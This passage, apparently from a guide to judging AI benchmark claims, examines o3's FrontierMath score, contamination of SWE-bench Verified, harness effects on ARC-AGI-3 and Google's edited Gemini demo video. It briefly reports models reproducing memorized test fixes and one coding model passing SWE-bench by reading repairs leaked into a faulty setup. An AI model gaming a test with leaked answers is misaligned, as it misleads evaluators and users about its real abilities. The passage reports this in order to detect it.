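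The gaps on the two benchmarks therefore seem to have somewhat different causes. On FrontierMath, the released model's score is close to OpenAI's lower December figure, so the settings probably explain most of the gap. On ARC-AGI-1, the released model at high effort scored 15 points below even the December run that used less computing. The released model was a different model with different training, which probably explains a good part of that shortfall.

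### Was the 25% claim false?

OpenAI probably did not misrepresent o3's 25% score on FrontierMath. Chen disclosed the aggressive settings when announcing the number, and the chart included the lower score. ARC Prize's tests show that a very expensive o3 system existed in December and performed well on puzzles that an outsider controlled. However, no outsider has reproduced the 25%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which is another reason for caution.

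The claim was still misleading as a guide to the product. The presenters said they were not launching o3 that day but planned to shortly after the end of January, so viewers had good reason to think the scores described the model they would soon be able to use. OpenAI also compared the 25% with scores below 2% for other models. The post *o3* argues that the darker bar is the fairer match for those earlier scores. On that basis, o3 scored three or four times as high as the previous best rather than twelve times, though this was still a large advance.

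Even experts drew the wrong conclusion from FrontierMath scores. The day after the announcement, Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. A few months later, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported no known case of o3-mini solving a recent IMO problem, although the model had scored 32% on FrontierMath at launch. The piece attributed this mainly to the IMO requiring proofs, while FrontierMath requires only a final answer. A note added after Glazer commented says that OpenAI's results had needed far longer reasoning than users could get.

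The 25% is best recorded as the score of an unreleased system with an unknown and probably very large computing budget. The 10% figure better reflects what a customer could achieve in April 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had yet reached 25% in Epoch AI's tests by September 2025.

### What changed in version 2 of FrontierMath

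There were early signs of the errors that led Epoch AI to replace version 1 of the test. The first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula that apparently nobody reported for four months. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. This had lowered the scores of GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 by one problem out of 48, or about 2 percentage points.

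In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the figure rose to 42%. Version 2, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

A model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the stored answer is wrong, so scores on version 1 of FrontierMath were too low on the whole. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose on version 2 while the rankings stayed broadly similar. A forecaster who puts version 1 and version 2 scores on the same trend line will mistake some of the increase caused by the corrections for improvement in the models.

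However, most of the rise since o3 is real progress. Digital Applied (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% on Tier 4 of the new version, roughly ten points ahead of the next model. That is about 36 of the tier's 41 private problems. With so few left to solve, the test can no longer distinguish well between the strongest models.

Epoch AI has since introduced a harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the score does not depend on a stored answer. Every model gets the same budget, which Adamczewski and Bloom set at $300 per problem in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems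 (3%). Because the budget is stated, readers can ask whether a higher score reported later came from spending more.

### Finding these details in an announcement

To identify the questions behind a score, a reader needs the benchmark's name, its version or date, the number of problems and any restriction to a subset. OpenAI's launch post for o3-mini stated that all runs of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, used the same 477 tasks, but it did not state the number of problems for FrontierMath.

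A chart's shading or caption often indicates how much computing produced a score. In the same post, OpenAI explained that the grey regions on its AIME chart showed a majority vote among 64 answers. A bar with two shades and no such explanation, like the one for o3 in December, is best read as two scores, and the lower one is usually the safer guide to ordinary use. Phrases such as "high compute" or "aggressive settings" are a reason to look for the number of attempts, the tokens per problem and the cost. If the developer gives none of these, the reader can't tell whether a customer could afford the result.

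## Checking who paid for the test and who had seen the questions

OpenAI ran o3 on FrontierMath itself. It had paid for the questions and had the answers to most of them. Few people who watched the launch in December 2024 knew this, because the details came out in stages over the following month.

### How the funding became public

FrontierMath began as a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman. Epoch AI then approached several possible sponsors and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. The agreement barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

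On December 20, launch day, Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not say at that point that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and many of them did not know that an AI company was paying. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong, saying that most contributors had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

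Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In a formal clarification that month, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but that it had not told them systematically.

*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. The economist Paul Romer went further in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, describing the affair as the "collapse" of FrontierMath. That overstates the damage, since the problems were as hard as before and Epoch AI could still test any company's models on them. The affair mainly cast doubt on the scores that OpenAI produced itself.

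### What OpenAI could see

When OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI was still preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said the institute could not vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on those problems.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, for version 1 of the benchmark, OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI held back the other 53 solutions. OpenAI had neither the text nor the solutions for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4.

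The Tier 4 arrangement gives more protection, because a company that has only the text of a problem can still pay mathematicians to solve it or look for an answer that many of its model's attempts reach.

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps such a promise. As Besiroglu described it, the promise covered only training, so OpenAI could still have used the problems to compare successive versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Marcus called on OpenAI to disclose how it had used the problems, but offered no evidence that it had broken the agreement.

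### How access can raise a score without fraud

A developer that owns a test or can see its questions may get a higher score in at least four ways without intending to cheat.

Training on the test questions is the most direct way that prior access to them can raise a model's score. This can happen by accident if the training text includes a copy of the test. The model then does better on those questions than on new ones, and testing it on a held-out set can reveal the difference.

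A developer can also train on similar questions. Anyone who has read a test knows its topics and answer formats and can buy or generate matching practice material. This is often legitimate. ARC Prize publishes training puzzles for this purpose, and OpenAI used them for o3-preview. Such practice raises a model's scores on both the original questions and held-out questions of the same kind, so comparing the two scores does not reveal it.

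Choosing settings by trial on the test is harder to classify. A developer might try ten prompts or token limits and keep whichever scores highest. A held-out set can reveal how much of the gain is luck, which is usually a small part. For a model with a true score of 25% on 250 questions, the standard error is 2.7 points. The best of ten equally good settings would score about 4 points too high, or less if the settings tend to succeed on the same questions. Settings that really suit this kind of question raise scores on both the test and the held-out set.

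Finally, a developer chooses which tests to report. A sponsor with early access to a test can see how its model scores before deciding whether to announce the result. The score may be accurate and every question new to the model, yet the test may still make the model look more capable than it is. Held-out questions from the same test cannot reveal this, so readers need results from tests that the developer did not choose.

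### How large an advantage a held-out set can reveal

Suppose that a developer has seen 250 problems, that the tester has held out another 50, and that the model's true score is 25% on both groups. The standard errors are 2.7 points for the shared problems and 6.1 for the held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.7² + 6.1²) = 6.7 points

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 13 points here. A model that scored 25% on the held-out problems would need about 38% on the shared ones for the difference to be significant. If training on the shared problems had added 8 points to the model's score on them, the comparison would detect it only about one time in five.

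Most of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out set. Holding out more problems helps, but even an equal split of the 300 would only lower the threshold to about 10 points.

Epoch AI has published three comparisons of this kind for OpenAI's models:

| Model and part of FrontierMath | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
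| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but its standard error is about 7.6 points, so it is not statistically significant. The result is compatible with either no advantage from access or an advantage of 20 points.

In Tier 4, both models did much better on the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was too closely fitted to the problems OpenAI had (overfitting). But the held-out problems may be easier. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, fits this pattern. Epoch AI reported that five of the eight problems it solved across two runs came from the held-out set. However, all three models faced the same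 held-out problems, so their results are not three independent pieces of evidence that those problems are easier.

If the held-out problems are easier, they could hide a real advantage on the shared ones. Only OpenAI has access to the shared problems, so models from Google or Anthropic can serve as a comparison. If those models also score about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap reflects difficulty. If their gap is larger than that of OpenAI's models, access may have helped OpenAI.

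Prior access to the questions matters less once a model solves almost all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that covers all 41 private problems in version 2, the model solved 40 of them and missed at most one that OpenAI had not seen, so memorized answers could not explain the score.

### Evidence of contamination in other tests

Most benchmarks have no held-out set, so researchers look for indirect signs of contamination. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on two mathematics tests. MATH-500 is older than all the models in the study. The AIME 2025 questions appeared in February 2025, so only models released after that could have trained on them.

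The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 for a later model, 0 for an earlier one)

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Using logits should make the relationship between the two tests roughly linear. γ measures how much better the later models did on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores would predict. If developers had trained on the AIME questions, γ should be positive.

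The estimate of γ was positive across the 90 models compared, but a shift at least this large would occur about 15% of the time if there were no real effect (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores, though they could not rule out modest contamination. Their test measures the average effect across all the models, so it could miss one developer that had trained on the questions. A clearly positive γ would not have proved contamination either, because newer models may have improved more on hard problems than on easy ones.

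The evidence is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI helped create and stopped using in 2026. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model cannot see. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes that used another name.

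The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task description word for word. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much in its questions.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name a faulty test requires, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from their descriptions alone. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter the description didn't mention and roughly which software version had introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, a rough indication of how much contamination might have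 added to the model's score. The best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. But the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete fixes, so the faults could raise or lower a score. OpenAI competes on these tests, so dropping them also affects how its models compare with others. But it published worked examples from SWE-bench Verified that outsiders can examine.

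### Degrees of independence

Tests labelled "independent" can differ in who paid for them, who owns the questions, who ran the model and who decided whether to publish the result, so it helps to check each of these.

| Score | Who paid for the test | Who owns the questions | Who ran the model | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
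| Epoch AI's scores on FrontierMath | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| ARC Prize's scores on ARC-AGI | Donors, including AI companies | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |

Epoch AI can test any model on FrontierMath and publish the result without OpenAI's approval. This makes its scores much more independent than OpenAI's own, as its low result for o3 showed. But Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems, so other testers cannot repeat its work unless OpenAI agrees. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on its benchmark pages, including *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

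ARC Prize controls its own questions. In November 2025 it launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme that certifies scores only if ARC Prize has run the model on its hidden puzzles. It announced at the same time that five AI companies had donated money for its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It said donations would not affect the scores.

Several rules in the ARC Prize testing policy support that promise. Donors get no privileged access to the hidden puzzles, and the foundation publishes their names. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the methods, but they do not check each result.

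The puzzles used for the main leaderboard are "semi-private", because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to test their models. It requires the companies not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, so it watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

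The written policy may not describe every test exactly. It caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists runs that cost $26,000 and $19,000.

Outside testers sometimes get a model before its release. ARC Prize published its o3-preview result on the day OpenAI presented the model, and Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before launch. Early access lets readers see an outsider's score alongside the developer's. It also gives the developer some influence, because the developer decides who gets the model early and could leave out a tester whose results it disliked.

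ARC Prize's policy limits a developer's control over the publication of poor results. The foundation publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after its public release, and sponsors cannot delay this. But because the deadline depends on a release, the policy would not clearly require ARC Prize to publish the old score if a developer changed a model after a poor result and released only the new version.

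Developers can also change their announcements after publication. Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra post after publishing it on September 3. Some changes raised Astra's scores, and some lowered those of Anthropic's models. A correction may be justified, but a reader who wants to compare launch numbers with later tests should save a dated copy of the announcement.

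### Whether developers should pay for tests

The main argument for developer funding is that hard tests are expensive. FrontierMath needed dozens of specialists to write and check original problems. A rough outside estimate, based partly on Epoch AI's job advertisements, put the cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI argues that working with industry sponsors also makes a benchmark more useful to the field. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath might have been smaller or easier, and outsiders would have had less to test models with.

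Critics can accept that developers should pay for tests and still object to what they get in return. OpenAI received ownership, exclusive access and, for a time, secrecy, but the mathematicians could have been paid without any of these. ARC Prize takes money from several companies without giving them its hidden puzzles. Epoch AI has changed its terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath*. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions but promises everyone the same terms.

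An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. It argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and scarce to support enough of this work. The fund would make testers less dependent on any one company. But the article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund with its founding members' money. The companies could still influence which tests got funded unless someone else made those decisions.

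Using unsolved problems also reduces the risk, because there is no answer for a sponsor to see. FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's test of open mathematical problems, does this. The protection lasts only until someone publishes a solution, so the tester has to keep finding new problems, which also costs money.

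## Separating the model from the software it was tested with

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest benchmark. ARC Prize had run the test itself, and on the same day it published two main results for Astra, 99.9% and 62.7%. Both results used the same model and the same hidden puzzles, and most of the difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

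### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. It has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the model learned in earlier ones.

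According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models such as Astra, and the last 55 are for a competition.

The score depends on how few actions the model needs. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions, a, with the number that a typical successful human tester needed, h. The level's score is

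(h/a)²

If people take 10 actions to finish a level and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than people, but a cap prevents this from making up for unfinished levels.

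Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the human testers on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game. If it had needed twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%. The final result is the average over all the games.

A score of 40% therefore does not mean that the model finished 40% of the games. The human figure for each level includes only people who completed it, so a score of 100% does not represent an average person. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

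### What each harness lets the model remember

A language model does not remember earlier requests on its own, so the harness has to supply the history of the game at every turn. The two harnesses do this differently.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how ARC Prize's standard harness worked in July. On each turn, the model received the current grid, a record of its past moves, and the brief notes it had written beside them. It reasoned privately, then replied with an action and any new notes. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply but discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see what it had done but not the plan behind it, unless it had written the plan down. ARC Prize did tell the model in its instructions that its entire reply would carry over.

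The harness also drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and takes up at least one character per cell, so the record holds at most 42 grids. In a longer game, the record no longer includes the model's first experiments.

ARC Prize calls the other harness the Provider Adapter, because it uses memory features that the model's provider designed. Astra has two. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can build on earlier plans, although ARC Prize cannot read them. *Compaction* shortens a long conversation by summarizing it, so the model keeps the main points of its early discoveries. OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and offers them to outside developers.

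### Astra's scores in the two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
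| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

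The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, against about $470 for the 62.7% run. A model that remembers its plans does not have to work out the game again at every turn. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. If "none" switches off private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would have to come mainly from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. The table includes no runs with only one of the two features, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

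Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Without private reasoning, a model may work through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. That would fit OpenAI's explanation of the low scores, but nobody has shown that it happened here. Some of the difference could also be chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

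### OpenAI's experiment with an earlier model

OpenAI had raised the problem of memory five weeks before Astra's launch. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The low scores surprised OpenAI because Sol had finished the much longer game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers read some of Sol's attempts and saw the model spending a long time on each move while making little progress.

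They then built a version of the harness with retained reasoning and compaction and ran Sol on the 25 public games again. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

The experiment kept the model and the games the same, so it is good evidence that memory made a large difference. But OpenAI ran it and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* shows how the new figure could change the apparent ranking. ARC Prize, an outside tester, ran Astra in September and found an even larger effect with the same two features, which makes OpenAI's result more credible.

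### How much better Astra was than Sol

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the harness. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so the 92-point gap reflects both a better model and a better memory.

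There are two fairer comparisons, both with the models at maximum effort:

| Comparison | Astra | Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different harnesses | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92 points |
| Standard harness for both | 62.7% | 7.8% | 55 points |
| OpenAI's memory features for both | 98.6% | 38.3% | 60 points |

The standard-harness comparison is better controlled because ARC Prize ran both models on the semi-private games. In the last row, Astra played the 55 semi-private games in ARC Prize's adapter, while Sol played the 25 public games in OpenAI's version of the harness.

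It is unclear which set of games is harder. The paper from the benchmark's launch describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored lower on the semi-private games, which fits the paper. If its score with OpenAI's features fell by the same proportion, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, the set Astra played. If the policy is right, Astra might score lower on the public games. Under the policy, differences of up to 15 points between the two sets are considered normal, and a 15-point drop would leave Astra at about 84%, compared with Sol's 38%.

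Astra therefore leads by at least 45 points under any of these assumptions, but the apparent size of its lead depends on the harness and on whether it is expressed in points or as a ratio. Astra's score was eight times Sol's in the standard harness and about two and a half times Sol's with OpenAI's features. These ratios are a poor guide to ability because ARC Prize squares the efficiency of each level, so a model that completes the same levels with half as many actions can quadruple its score.

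A large gain on this benchmark also does not imply large gains everywhere. TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's broader index, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

### The case for a neutral harness

ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It said in its paper that the official leaderboard would use no harness. By this it meant no software designed for the task, since even a minimal interface involves choices about what the model sees. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence separately from the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. It argued that a truly general AI would not need task-specific software to handle a new task.

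ARC Prize had evidence that scores from special harnesses can be misleading. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. A harness can apparently supply a strategy that works for some games but not others. To make the same point, ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

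Later results on the 25 public games show how much such software can raise a model's score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Sol scored 95% with this harness, 38% with OpenAI's and 13% with the official one, all on the same games. For the 95% score, the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun the games on which Sol had scored below 80 and kept the better result for each, which biases the total upwards. ARC Prize has not verified the score.

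This evidence is a strong reason to keep harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 off the main leaderboard. It is a weaker reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses for all kinds of work. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would become part of the models' own interfaces. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became a built-in feature of OpenAI's o1.

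### The case for the developer's harness

OpenAI mainly argues that the standard harness tests its models under a condition they were not trained for and that users of its products do not encounter. OpenAI trains its models to retain their private reasoning during a conversation, and they also retain it in ChatGPT and Codex. On this view, the standard harness's results reflect a handicap that the tester introduced. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use the same settings as its products.

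The comparison with people strengthens this argument, because ARC Prize's human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next. A harness that preserves the model's plans is therefore closer to the conditions in which people played. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could run code. In a maze game, it wrote its own programs to find routes and predict the movements of patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the same defence does not apply, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

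OpenAI overstates its case if it means that no customer is affected by the handicap. Its post advises developers to switch from an older interface to the one that retains reasoning, which suggests that some still use the older one. Their software may get results closer to those in the standard harness.

A harness that gives every model the same interface can also affect some models more than others. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. In response to OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize said that it doesn't use provider-specific settings for its official scores, to keep comparisons fair.

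Results for newer models suggest that the choice still affects some companies' models more than others. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for the Claude model, apparently with an adapter. If so, Claude scores about 16 points lower in the standard harness, OpenAI's model 30 points lower and Google's 48 points lower. Claude may be better at writing useful notes, which is a real ability, or the standard harness may suit the way Anthropic trains its models. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

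ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them separately. Adapter scores are the better guide to what a customer can get from a well-built product, but the leading models now score so close to 100% that the results barely distinguish them. Standard-harness scores still distinguish them and can be compared over a longer period. The best score on the semi-private games was 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Sol reached 7.8% in July, Astra 62.7% in September and Claude Fable 5.2 81.2% in November. A forecaster who switched to adapter scores in September would overstate the rise.

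### Harnesses and providers on other benchmarks

Memory matters more in a long game than in a test of separate questions, so ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case. In a newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reviewed the choices testers must make on more ordinary benchmarks and estimated how much each one matters.

The wording of the instructions mattered little for current models. Four widely used software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, each word the instructions differently, and they do not all use the same setting for randomness in a model's answers. When Epoch AI varied both for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI did not find the differences statistically significant.

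The harness matters much more when a model has to carry out a task in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15 points. Those gaps are large enough to reverse the order of two competing models. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test.

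The other major source of variation is the *API provider*, the company whose servers run the model for the tester. Many providers offer the same open-weight models, and in principle their results should be similar. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

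Problems with how providers served the model, rather than a change in the model itself, halved its science score. Some providers rejected requests when they received too many, returned empty answers or cut answers off. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In tests of a different model, one provider never received the reasoning setting, so low, medium and high effort all produced the same score. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It does not normally do this for the scores it publishes, so the range shows how inaccurate a careless test can be rather than the usual error in those scores.

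Even with a reliable provider, the type of interface can affect a model's score. On tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. Testers like the standard interface because it lets them run models from many companies with the same code.

### When the outside score is too low

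Most of these faults lower a model's score. A capable model can fail because of a lost connection or a missing memory feature, but such faults rarely help a weak model succeed. In one exception described by The Decoder, a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench because a faulty test setup contained the later history of each software project. The model looked up the existing repairs there instead of working them out.

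An independent score well below the launch score may therefore mean only that the tester failed to get the model working properly, especially just after a release. Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at running the newer GLM-4.6 than more established models, though providers tend to fix such faults over time.

Testers often look for faults by trying to reproduce a score they already know. This is sensible, but a tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the result matches the developer's is no longer providing a fully independent check. Adjusting the harness separately for each model also makes the models harder to compare. Epoch AI's solution is to choose the harness based on the purpose of the test. A simple shared harness is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming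 tool.

Before trusting a low score from an outside test, a reader can check whether the tester used the developer's own servers, how many requests failed and whether the model often ran out of tokens. For long tasks, the reader can also check whether the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning. These details may be in published logs or replays if they are not in the score table.

If the developer used its own harness and the tester used a generic one, an older model run in both can give a rough idea of how much the harness affects the score. Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores of 13.3% and 38.3% provided this comparison five weeks before Astra's launch. Readers could not have predicted the exact size of Astra's gap from them, but they had good reason to ask which harness had produced the 99.9%.

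## Judging demonstration videos and announced discoveries

Some of the most influential launch claims come without a score. On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In the video, a person talks to the model while showing it drawings, objects and tricks, and the model seems to watch through a camera, listen and answer almost at once. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explained how Google had made it.

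Gemini had not responded to live video or to speech. Google took still frames from the footage, typed its questions, and shortened both the waits and the answers. In three of the scenes, the difference looked like this:

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | The model identifies the material after the person squeezes the duck and mentions the squeak | A still image, then a typed note that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
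| Cups and ball | The model keeps track of a ball under moving cups | The ball's starting position, two worked examples and stills of each swap |
| World map | The model invents a guessing game when asked for an idea | The rules of the game and a sample round with a wrong and a right guess |

### How the prompts helped the model

Google published much of this information itself on launch day. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog, included typed prompts and stills for several tasks.

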